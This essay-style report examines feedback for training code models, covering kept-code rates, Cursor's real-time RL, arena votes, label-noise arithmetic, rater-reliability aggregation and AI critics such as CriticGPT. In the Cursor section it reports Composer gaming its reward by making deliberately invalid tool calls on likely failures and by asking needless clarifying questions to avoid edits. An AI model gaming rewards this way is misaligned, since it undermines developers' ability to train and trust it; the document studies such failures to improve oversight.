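Users may keep code without checking it closely, so code that survives isn't necessarily good. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in vibe-coded commits, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, and 55.9% in commits where both the user and the agent contributed code. Baumann and colleagues say the higher rate could reflect better-targeted code or less scrutiny. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in the shared ones. The projects may also have differed, so the comparison doesn't show that careless review caused the vulnerabilities. Rewarding a model for code that users keep would still favour vibe coding, even though those commits had about three times as many new security problems per line.

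Bugs may also appear long after the user accepts the code. A user can commit the averaging function today and first run it on an empty list in six months, when the training system will already have counted the code as a success.

### Complaints, and what Cursor's agent learned

Follow-up messages can reveal faults in work that the user accepted, but an objection doesn't always mean the agent did badly. Users in SWE-chat corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns, but an AI judge gave 87.5% of sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100. The most common kind of user had a clear goal and corrected the agent's work in detail. Such a person will probably complain more than someone who never reads the code, even if the agent does equally well for both. Silence is just as ambiguous, since the user may be satisfied, have fixed the problem by hand,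 or have given up.

Cursor uses reactions like these to train its agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), describe a cycle in which the company collects users' responses, converts them into rewards, updates the model, and checks it on standard tests before release. It can put out a new version every five hours. In a comparison between versions on live users, Cursor reports these changes:

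| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits remain in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The company is again reporting on its own product, and it gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewarded, so an independent measure, such as bugs discovered later, would be more convincing. The shorter wait might explain some of the drop in complaints.

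Cursor discloses more about what went wrong. Composer uses tool calls, which are structured commands to read a file or run a program, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because they didn't lower its reward as failed attempts did. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

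The second, subtler problem was that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's reward never discouraged further questions, however many Composer asked, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. The company noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, though it doesn't explain exactly how. More questions might otherwise be welcome, since Claude Code, the most common agent in SWE-chat, stopped to ask one in only about 3% of turns.

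Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because real users want to get something done and will react when it fails. That is plausible for broken tool calls and needless questions, which users can see. It is less convincing for the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which were wrong but passed the raters' own tests. Users don't complain about a fault they haven't found, and they may not find it in time, because Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

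### Votes between two running programs

A vote at least asks people directly for their judgement, so researchers don't have to infer it from behaviour. On BigCodeArena, a public platform that Zhuo and colleagues described in October 2025, a user types a request and two anonymous models each write a program. The user tries both programs as they run, can edit and rerun the code, and then votes for one program, a tie or "both bad". The platform shows the models' names only after the vote.

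Over five months, the platform recorded more than 14,000 conversations from over 500 internet addresses. The researchers removed conversations that had fewer than two requests or in which no code ran, which left 4,731 votes. The voters were unpaid but got free access to leading models in return. Most of the publicity was in open-source communities. The researchers also recruited 15 volunteers with programming expertise and required them to make at least two requests per conversation. Because the filter removed shorter conversations, these volunteers may have supplied a disproportionate share of the votes.

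Two experienced programmers judged 470 of the comparisons again without seeing the original votes. They agreed with the voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. The voters therefore agreed with the programmers about as often as the programmers agreed with each other, which is a good result for unpaid voting. But this agreement shows shared preferences, and people with the same preferences can also miss the same faults. In 72% of the recorded sessions with running web pages and games, users used the program for 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to notice a broken button but probably too short to find a fault that appears only on unusual input.

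Zhuo and colleagues then tested whether AI judges would agree with the votes more often if they were given the programs' output, including screenshots, as well as the code. Agreement rose for 13 of the 15 general-purpose models tested. The best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, went from 58.7% with the code alone to 66.2% with the output, and GPT-4o went from 54.6% to 63.8%. Agreement fell for the other two models, both versions of InternVL3, and the larger one dropped from 57.3% to 46.8%. The judges chose between the two programs and a tie, so random guessing would score about 33%. Even with the output, the best judge disagreed with about a third of the votes, and a developer who used it as a reward model would add its mistakes to the voters' own.

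The votes show which programs people prefer when they seek out a free comparison site and choose what to request. About 36% of the requests concerned web pages and 16% concerned games, where much of the quality is visible on the screen. The votes provide little evidence of how easy the code would be to maintain, since voters didn't have to maintain it. They may also provide little evidence of what programmers need if they can't paste their employer's code into a public website, as at a bank.

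Some kinds of users may also vote more often than others. If half of all users want quick scripts and half want code they can maintain, but the first group is four times as likely to vote, that group will cast about 80% of the votes. Collecting more votes won't change this share. A developer who knows which group each voter belongs to can correct the proportions, but only if every group casts some votes.

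Where feedback is collected also affects the results. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected votes inside programmers' own editors. Their model rankings differed from those of existing evaluations, which they attribute to the different mix of tasks and data. Preferences were consistent across programming languages but varied a lot with the type of task.

A single vote on an agent's long session leaves out most of what happened. Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models, combines several kinds of feedback from live sessions to rank agents. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) instead replays recorded sessions with different agents, using an AI model to imitate how the original user would have responded. When 16 developers read replays of their own sessions with three agents, 14 changed how they ranked the agents and 10 changed their first choice.

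The new rankings may be wrong, because in about half of the replays in a separate test, the simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested. But the developers' first opinions clearly weren't very settled. When Kim and colleagues replayed 58 sessions with five models, the best model also depended on how the user gave instructions, such as whether they listed every detail at the start or made requests as the work went on. Feedback from people who work one way may therefore favour a model that suits others less well.

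## Is a little good feedback worth more than a lot of poor feedback?

Users' clicks and votes are plentiful, while a careful verdict can take a programmer several minutes. Enough clicks and votes can match a smaller amount of careful feedback if their errors are random, and it is fairly easy to calculate how many are needed. But collecting more doesn't help when raters share the same errors.

### How many poor labels match a good one?

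Suppose two programs are close in quality, and raters who made no errors would choose program A 52% of the time. Random flips at rate e shrink A's two-point lead over 50% by a factor of 1 − 2e. The chance variation in the results stays about the same, and it falls only with the square root of the number of labels. Detecting a lead half as large therefore takes four times as many labels. For close choices, a label is worth roughly this fraction of an error-free one:

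(1 − 2e)²

| Error rate | Value of one label | Labels needed to match 1,000 with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 1,270 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 2,250 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 5,060 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 20,250 |

A thousand labels with 5% errors are about as useful as 810 error-free ones, and it takes about 5,060 labels with 30% errors to match that thousand. Careful raters have an even bigger advantage when the choice is clearer. If one answer would win 88% of error-free comparisons, it takes about 8,600 labels with 30% errors to match the same thousand, because random flips add a lot of variation to choices that would otherwise mostly agree.

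Careful labels also cost more. The developers in Liu, Nguyen and colleagues' study spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair. At that pace, 1,000 labels take 130 hours and cost $6,500 at $50 an hour, a rate IBTimes Australia mentioned for some assignments. The 5,060 poorer labels cost less in total only if each costs under $1.28, enough for 92 seconds of work at the same wage. Lowering the wage for both sets wouldn't change the 92-second limit.

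Quick raters can beat that limit. Mokhova and colleagues' raters took about 40 seconds per pair, although they weren't looking for bugs. At that speed, 5,060 labels take 56 hours, less than half as long as the careful set takes. But if hurrying raised the error rate to 40%, the quick raters would need 225 hours. A developer needs to know how fast errors increase as raters speed up, and what the raters charge.

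Collecting more labels doesn't correct errors that raters share. Suppose 90% of fully informed raters would prefer an averaging function that handles an empty list to a shorter one that crashes. If 70% of the actual raters never try an empty list and always pick the shorter function, and the rest choose as informed raters would, the safer function wins only 27% of comparisons. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 shrinks the margin of error from about nine percentage points to about one, but the estimate still centers on 27%, not 90%.

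As the number of labels grows, even a small error shared by all the raters soon exceeds the error from chance. With n labels on a close choice, the typical chance error is about 50/√n percentage points, so a shared habit that shifts the raters' choices by three points adds more error than chance after about 280 labels.

### What happens when developers add more data?

Real datasets contain both kinds of error, so the formula can't predict how much more data will help. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* trained reward models on increasing amounts of data from four public datasets. Larger training sets improved accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset. The biggest gains were on PKU-SafeRLHF, where each doubling of the data added an average of 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. On RewardBench, which covers a wider range of tasks, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score.

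In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. This doesn't show that the smaller set's labels were more accurate, because the datasets also cover different subjects, and a safety dataset has an advantage on questions about safety.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of better labels on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and trained eight reward models on those. About a third of the requests were about coding and debugging.

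Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked pairs by hand over about nine months. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, for a total of roughly 100,000, or less than half a percent of the final dataset. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The annotators could use search engines and AI assistants, and had an AI model run any code that might be incorrect, but they made the final decision themselves.

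AI models did the rest of the labelling. In each of eight rounds, the team trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on human ones. For each pair it got wrong, the team looked for up to eight similar pairs and had AI models label them, giving those models similar human-labelled pairs as examples. In the last stage, which involved no people, the software kept a public label only if it matched the prediction of a reward model trained on the human-checked data. The label also had to match either the AI judges' choice or the prediction of the best reward model from the earlier rounds.

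The table shows how reward models scored after eight rounds, averaged over several general tests, before the final automatic stage.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All the collected pairs, with their original labels | 72.2 |
| Pairs that AI models approved without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Pairs approved with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same pairs, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

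These comparisons don't hold quantity fixed, but more data can't explain the gain of nearly 11 points. Each filtered set is smaller than the full collection, and the set with reversed labels has no more pairs than the original. In a related test, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs gave no improvement over the team's starting model.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also compared three ways for people to check labels. The same annotators worked on three similar subsets of the data, which had produced reward models within 0.6 points of each other before any checking. This comparison comes closest to holding quantity fixed, although each method could remove a different number of pairs. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose from 71.0 to 71.4, a gain smaller than the original difference between subsets. With AI-written notes on what to look for, it rose to 72.1,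 and with the full procedure, including search and AI tools, it reached 74.2. Unaided reading did little here, so paying more people to do it might not have helped much.

The team's best-known result is that about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to outscore the best previous open one, which had 70 billion. The underlying model and the training differed as well as the data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about label quality. All these scores come from general tests of reward models, and none measures how well a policy trained with those models writes code.

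The final dataset still has errors. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the automatic stage had kept. The roughly 100,000 human labels also influenced the selection of millions of others, so a blind spot among fewer than 20 annotators could affect many of those labels too.

### Are people or AI models better at labelling code?

From their experience with the project, Liu, Zeng and colleagues concluded that AI models label mathematics and coding questions more efficiently and reliably than human annotators, who may not be experts in every area. They then had people and AI models label human-checked pairs again and measured how often the new labels matched the old ones:

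| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

AI models did better than unaided people only with human guidance. If the original labels were all correct and the remaining errors were random, an objective label from the best method would be worth nearly two labels from unaided people.

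However, the original labels came from people who had used AI tools and detailed guidelines, which favors any method that works similarly. The percentages therefore measure consistency with the project's procedure as much as accuracy. The objective questions also included factual and mathematical ones, with no separate figure for code.

### Specialist labels can be good for one purpose and poor for another

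For the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach and prohibited raters from using language models, though raters could search the web. The engineers who rated its 8,857 code pairs wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. The researchers removed contested pairs and any pair for which even one rater thought neither answer was valid.

A reward model trained only on these code pairs was surprisingly bad at recognising correct code. On JudgeBench, where each coding question asks which of two programs is correct, it scored 54.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on a smaller set of 4,918 pairs, all from science and mathematics, scored 66.7%. Judging by the published scores, JudgeBench appears to have only 42 coding questions, so the gap is about five questions. The gap was smaller on the code section of RM-Bench, another test, where the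 code-trained model scored 65.5% and the other model 68.5%.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that these tests measure only correctness, while their raters were also told to judge comments and coding style. Results across all subjects in RM-Bench support this. The code-trained model chose the better answer 94.0% of the time when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but only 52.2% of the time when the worse answer was.

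The same labels may be more useful for everyday programming. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with a reward model that had learned from the code, science and general pairs together. The policy's coding score on WildBench, a collection of realistic requests, rose from 51.7 to 62.0, compared with 57.6 when they used an older reward model. The code pairs made up only part of the training data, so they may not account for the whole gain.

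### How far can a few written comments go?

A choice between two programs provides at most one bit of information, while a sentence can identify the fault and suggest a repair. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much written feedback could help CodeGen-Mono, a code model with 6.1 billion parameters. The model is very weak by current standards, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

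The researchers began with 321 beginner-level Python problems from MBPP that the model had failed to solve in 30 attempts each. For each problem, a rater chose an incorrect program that looked fairly easy to fix, explained the fault and wrote a repair. One program, for example, added up the three smallest numbers in a list instead of the three smallest positive numbers. The rater pointed this out and said that the program needed to ignore zero and negative numbers.

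The researchers used 44 of these examples to train a second copy of the model to repair code by following written feedback. They then gave this copy the feedback on 128 other problems, and for 78 of them it produced at least one repair that passed the tests. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on those 78 repaired programs and tested it on 100 separate problems.

| Training programs | Problems solved on the first attempt |
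|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% |
| Repairs by the model, using human feedback | 36% |
| Repairs and feedback by InstructGPT, with one example in the prompt | 19% |
| Repairs and feedback by InstructGPT, with two examples | 25% |

The programs used for training in these comparisons covered the same problems, so quantity was roughly fixed. The three-point lead over human repairs is small for a test with 100 problems, but the lead over InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, is much larger. Chen and colleagues also varied the quantity of InstructGPT's feedback, using up to 200 problems. More feedback helped a little, but the results never reached 36%.

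InstructGPT wrote the repairs as well as the feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the comments. Still, in samples of 50, human comments addressed an average of 1.8 bugs, while InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. About 14% of InstructGPT's comments said that nothing needed fixing, even though every program was wrong, and 8% were irrelevant.

The paper counts 122 pieces of human feedback, from the 44 examples and the 78 successful repairs. But raters also wrote feedback on the 50 problems for which no repair passed, so the method needed 172. Raters earned an average of $23 for each piece of feedback and its repair, which took 27 minutes, or about $4,000 in total. The researchers also checked that the feedback was correct and used only repairs that passed the tests. The experiment therefore shows what a small amount of checked feedback can do, and unchecked comments might do much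 less.

Later work, mostly using feedback from machines, supports the general idea of training on written feedback. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that written criticism carries more information than a score and costs less than a complete solution. Their methods did better than training on scores alone in puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, but the team didn't test them on code.

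*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems using error messages, failed tests and the model's own successful programs. A copy of the model, given this information, indicated which parts of each answer to change. The trained model solved 48.8% of the problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, which used only a numerical reward. Feedback during training came from half of the tests, and the final scores were based on the full set. The advantage nearly disappeared with smaller models, probably because they were worse at interpreting the feedback.

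Extra information doesn't always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied a similar method to code for graphics processors. Success averaged 26.3% with feedback from running the code and 30.4% without it. The results varied a lot between the three runs, but each was slightly worse with feedback.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied tasks that are harder to check, and used a strong AI model in place of a human expert. Reward models were trained to reproduce the expert's written reasoning as well as its score. This worked as well as training directly on the expert's scores, but needed only a third as many expert judgements for short stories and a tenth as many for research plans. Reward models that learned only from the numerical scores were much easier for the model being trained to exploit.

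None of these later experiments compares human comments with AI comments on code. Chen and colleagues expected the gap between the two to narrow as models improved, and human feedback may no longer have the advantage it had in 2023. Feedback quality still seems to matter. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, calls it the key factor in performance and reports that models trained specifically to criticise do better than models that criticise their own work.

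### The case for large, noisy datasets

A small dataset can leave out whole areas of programming. Suppose a particular library appears in one of every 2,000 requests. A random set of 1,000 pairs has a 61% chance of not including it, while a set of 5,060 has only an 8% chance. The two sets have equal value under the formula for label value if 5% of the labels in the smaller set and 30% in the larger one are wrong, but the formula doesn't include coverage. Even in HelpSteer3-Preference, which covers 14 programming languages, Rust, R and Bash each make up only about 1% of the code pairs, or roughly 90 to 100 pairs.

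Some mistakes also do less harm than one might expect. *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback* (2025) used about 1,900 students' comments on faulty programs to train models to give programming feedback. The models' feedback became more accurate than with prompting alone, even though some of the students' comments were wrong. The experiment didn't include a smaller set of expert comments, so it doesn't show whether those would have worked better.

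The other objection is that strict filtering can remove the hardest examples. Chen and colleagues asked raters to choose programs that looked easy to fix, and the final training set left out every problem that the repair model couldn't solve. When Wang and colleagues discarded pairs with large disagreements, they recognised that a rater might have missed something important. Those pairs may be the ones that would teach a reward model about subtle bugs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that not all the pairs they discarded were wrong or useless.

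Filtering by agreement can even make the labels on difficult pairs less accurate. Suppose each rater has a one-in-three chance of noticing a subtle bug, and anyone who misses it chooses the faulty program. If three raters judge independently, they all choose correctly about 4% of the time, all choose wrongly about 30% of the time, and disagree the rest of the time. A developer who keeps only unanimous pairs discards two thirds of these examples, and 89% of the remaining labels are wrong, compared with 67% of individual labels without the filter.

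## How can human feedback on code be made more reliable?

The simplest safeguard is to ask several people and take the majority verdict. If three raters each misjudge 20% of programs and their mistakes are independent, exactly two of them will err on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6% of programs, and all three will err on 0.2³ = 0.8%. The majority is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half the error rate of one rater, but this requires three times as many ratings. Five raters would lower the error rate to 5.8%.

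Shared mistakes limit how much extra raters can help. Suppose 10% of the programs have a fault that every rater misses, and each rater errs independently on about 11% of the rest. Each rater is then wrong 20% of the time overall. A majority vote of three is wrong 13.1% of the time, and adding more raters cannot bring that below 10%.

### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each rater's error rate without knowing any of the right answers. Noise-corrected losses, by contrast, usually assume one error rate for a whole dataset. The paper dealt with errors in patients' medical records, but its method works for any labels that several people give to the same items.

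Suppose three raters judge whether each of 100 programs is correct. They all agree on 50. On the other 50, rater 1 disagrees with the other two eight times, rater 2 twelve times and rater 3 thirty times. For simplicity, assume that half the programs are correct and that each rater is equally accurate on correct and incorrect ones.

1. Treat the majority verdicts as provisional answers. Rater 1 matches them on 92 programs, rater 2 on 88 and rater 3 on 70, which gives a first estimate of each rater's accuracy.
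2. Use those accuracies to work out how far to trust each verdict. When the other two outvote rater 1, the odds in favour of the majority are (0.88/0.12) × (0.70/0.30) ÷ (0.92/0.08) = 1.49, so the majority has only a 60% chance of being right.
3. Recalculate the raters' accuracies with these probabilities. Rater 1 now gets 40% of the credit for each of the eight disputed programs, instead of none.
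4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The estimates settle at 97% for rater 1, 82% for rater 2 and 63% for rater 3. When the other two outvote rater 1, rater 1 now has an 84% chance of being right, so the final label goes against the majority. The full version of the method estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake a rater makes, such as false positives and false negatives.

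The procedure never uses a known answer, so it estimates each rater's reliability entirely from their agreement with the other raters. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this a "popularity contest for labels". Suppose two raters never test programs on an empty list, a third always does, and 20 of 100 programs fail only on that input. If the three agree on everything else, the procedure estimates the careless raters' accuracy at 100% and the careful rater's at 80%.

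*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares the method with majority voting in two situations. The method does better when most raters answer carelessly, because it can pick out the few good ones. It does worse when there are two types of item and some raters are experts in only one, because it gives their labels too much weight on the other. The same could happen with a rater who knows web pages well but not databases. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula for how well a rater is likely to judge, and reports that the resulting reward models put more weight on factual accuracy.

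*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the Dawid-Skene approach to prepare preference pairs for DPO. Its method, RGPO, estimates how often each rater picks the better answer, picks the worse one or calls a tie. It drops any pair that is most likely a tie, then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51.

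Llama-3-8B was trained on MultiPref, which has labels from 227 people, and tested against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. Its win rate was 43.7% with ordinary DPO and 46.6% with RGPO. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of Llama's gain came from the new labels, since changing only the weights didn't help. But RGPO also classed 29% of the pairs as ties, up from 12%, so part of the benefit may come from leaving out contested pairs.

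RGPO also helped on HelpSteer2, which doesn't record who gave each label. The researchers used each label's position in the list in place of the rater's identity, so the gains probably didn't come mainly from knowing which raters were reliable. They didn't test RGPO on a code benchmark, and they describe code as a different kind of task, one that typically has objectively right answers.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, also use the policy's own predictions to decide which labels to trust. If a rater is 90% reliable but the policy gives the chosen answer only a 10% chance of being better, they treat the label as having a 50% chance of being right. The method raised win rates on general requests by up to seven points, but they warn that it might fail if the starting model is badly misaligned. With code, if the policy tends to leave out the check for an empty list, the method could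 discount the labels of the one rater who tests for it.

### Combining marks on single lines

Wong and Tan (2025), in *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, weight feedback on code by each rater's reliability. In their method, cRLHF, several raters mark each line of a program as right or wrong. Every line starts with even odds of being right. A "right" mark from a rater with accuracy p multiplies those odds by p/(1 − p), and a "wrong" mark divides them by the same amount.

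For example, if a rater with 80% accuracy marks a line wrong, while raters with 70% and 60% accuracy mark it right, the odds that the line is right are (0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4) ÷ (0.8/0.2) = 0.875. This is a 47% chance, so the line counts as wrong. The program's reward is the share of its lines that count as right, and no reward model is needed. The researchers estimate each rater's accuracy partly from 19 opening questions whose answers they already know.

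The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If three raters with 80% accuracy all overlook the same fault for the same reason, it gives the faulty line a 98% chance of being right. The reward could also encourage a policy to pad its programs, because a program with one fatal line gets a reward of 0.75 if it has four lines but 0.95 if it has 20. Raters also can't mark a missing check, because it has no line of its own.

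Wong and Tan had ten students, from beginners to experts, mark programs as coursework. For each model, the students marked solutions to 15 problems from LeetCode, a practice site. Wong and Tan then used PPO to train 17 open code models with up to 15 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in the percentage of problems solved, by number of attempts.

| Benchmark | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
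|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| MBPP | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

This is very weak evidence. On HumanEval with one attempt, eight models improved, six stayed the same and three got worse. InCoder-6B accounts for more than half of the net gain, and most of the changes are small enough to be chance variation in the programs sampled. Wong and Tan also compared each trained model only with its untrained version, so the results don't show whether reliability weights work better than a majority vote, or the students' marks better than ordinary tests. They acknowledge that the small amount of feedback limits what the experiment could show.

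### An AI critic for human raters

Better ways of combining verdicts can't recover a bug that no rater found. To help raters find more bugs, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to quote parts of a program and explain what was wrong with them (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

Contractors created most of the training data for CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, by inserting subtle bugs into Python answers that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and the researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered program. The researchers trained a reward model on those comparisons and used it to train CriticGPT with PPO.

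McAleese and colleagues also had contractors write their own reviews. The contractors came from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code, consult manuals and turn down tasks. They still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, in order of importance: the human reviews were short, the contractors lacked some knowledge, such as familiarity with certain Python libraries, and the bugs were difficult. They expect some people could beat the models, but consider these contractors typical of those who produce training data.

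Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time when the bugs were inserted. When the bugs occurred naturally, they preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time. The natural bugs are a fairer test, since CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted ones. But a rater had already caught all of them, so this result is weak evidence about the natural bugs that people miss.

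Known bugs made the contractors' judgements more consistent. They agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug than on whether it was complete or included trivial complaints. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed more when they had a description of an inserted bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in tests judged by GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues suspect that lower agreement led to a worse reward model. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and the critics may also have done worse because unaltered programs contain fewer serious faults to learn from.

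The best-known result comes from running CriticGPT on many answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person checked the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they marked down only 6% to a similar degree. Most of these answers weren't code.

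The 24% covers only answers to which CriticGPT had objected, so the comparison is less impressive than it looks. If CriticGPT objected to a quarter of all the "flawless" answers, for example, people would mark down 6% of all those answers, the same as without a critique. The critic would still save a lot of work by showing people which answers to recheck. Some of the 24% could also be false alarms that the second person believed.

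CriticGPT invented bugs much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones, and the researchers didn't know which balance between the two would produce the best labels. When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, they deleted some of its comments and occasionally added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than in reviews people wrote alone. Contractors preferred the joint reviews to purely human ones 60% of the time.

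These results measure the quality of reviews, but the purpose was to train a better policy. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. Testing this would have meant training one policy with the critic's help and another without, which was too expensive. They point out that critics could introduce new, consistent errors into the labels, which might make the policy worse.

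One of their experiments did measure labels directly. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard competition problem passed its tests, and they couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early critic didn't significantly improve their choices. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in those pairs either.

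### Newer reviewers

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. OpenAI has since built a more capable successor that can read a whole project and run code. In the paper's tests, a model with these abilities found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than it did when it saw only the changed lines.

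Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had written all the code, the figure was 46%. These are rough measures of the reviewer's accuracy, since a programmer may act on a harmless suggestion or ignore a correct one. OpenAI is also reporting on its own product.

The automated reviewer deliberately leaves out some possible bugs to avoid false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues think that automatic checks in training can be more sensitive. A human rater working with an AI critic falls between these two cases, because the label is for training but the rater still has to check each comment and may believe a false one.

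Other tools direct people's attention without giving a verdict. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Rigby, 2026) describes ARCTIC, which ranks the parts of a change that most need human scrutiny. On a test of quality estimation, this ranking did 2.4 times as well as an existing AI reviewer with a fifth of the tokens. Rigby also reports no defects from changes that programmers reviewed themselves after the launch, though some may not have been found yet. These results concern finished code at work, so they don't show whether either tool would improve the labels that train a model.

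### How AI help makes raters' mistakes alike

Showing raters the same AI critic's review can make each of them more accurate but their majority vote less accurate, because they then share the critic's mistakes. Suppose five raters each miss 30% of faulty programs independently, so that their majority vote misses about 16%. If all five instead accept an AI review that misses 20%, each rater improves, but the majority vote now misses 20%, up from 16%. The raters also always agree, which makes the labels look more reliable than before.

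People who are given an existing code review tend to look at the parts of the code it mentions, though they don't copy it completely. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in 12 small Java and Python programs, then had 29 developers write 72 reviews. Some developers started without a review, some with one by ChatGPT, and some with one that listed every planted fault, which the researchers presented as AI-written.

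| Starting point | Planted faults found (median) | Different lines with comments | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 484 | 42 minutes |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 371 | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | 100% | 407 | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers added very few of the rest. They kept 89% of ChatGPT's points, many of them minor, and their comments covered fewer parts of the programs. They therefore found about as many serious faults as unaided developers did, but were more likely to find the same ones. The differences in time could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the AI review saved time.

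Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the AI review only after they have finished their own. Developers may not like that order, since in a field experiment for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* they generally preferred a version that gave them the AI's review at the start, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Anyone collecting training labels could record each rater's verdict before and after the rater sees the AI review. The first verdict would be the rater's independent opinion, and any change would show how much the AI influenced them.

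The risk is greater when the critic and the policy are the same model, because the critic may tend to miss the bugs the policy writes. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites research on models that repeatedly produce the same wrong answer, which weakens methods for detecting errors. OpenAI's reviewer and coding agent share an underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer remains similarly effective on code by people and by Codex, but in their test on known bugs it consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's. They had no direct way to measure whether the model was learning to avoid its own checks.

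Developers can at least plan for a critic they supply themselves, but not for a chatbot that contractors consult in secret.

### Comparing the practical measures

Developers can also change how they choose raters and what they ask them to do. These measures work on different kinds of mistake:

| Measure | What it mainly reduces | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | Mistakes from lack of skill | Blind spots that skilled people share |
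| Running the code | Missed crashes and wrong outputs | Faults on inputs that nobody tries |
| Clear criteria | Disagreement about what the label means | Faults that the criteria don't mention |
| More time | Hurried oversights | Faults that raters don't know to look for |
| "Unsure" option | Forced guesses | Confident mistakes |
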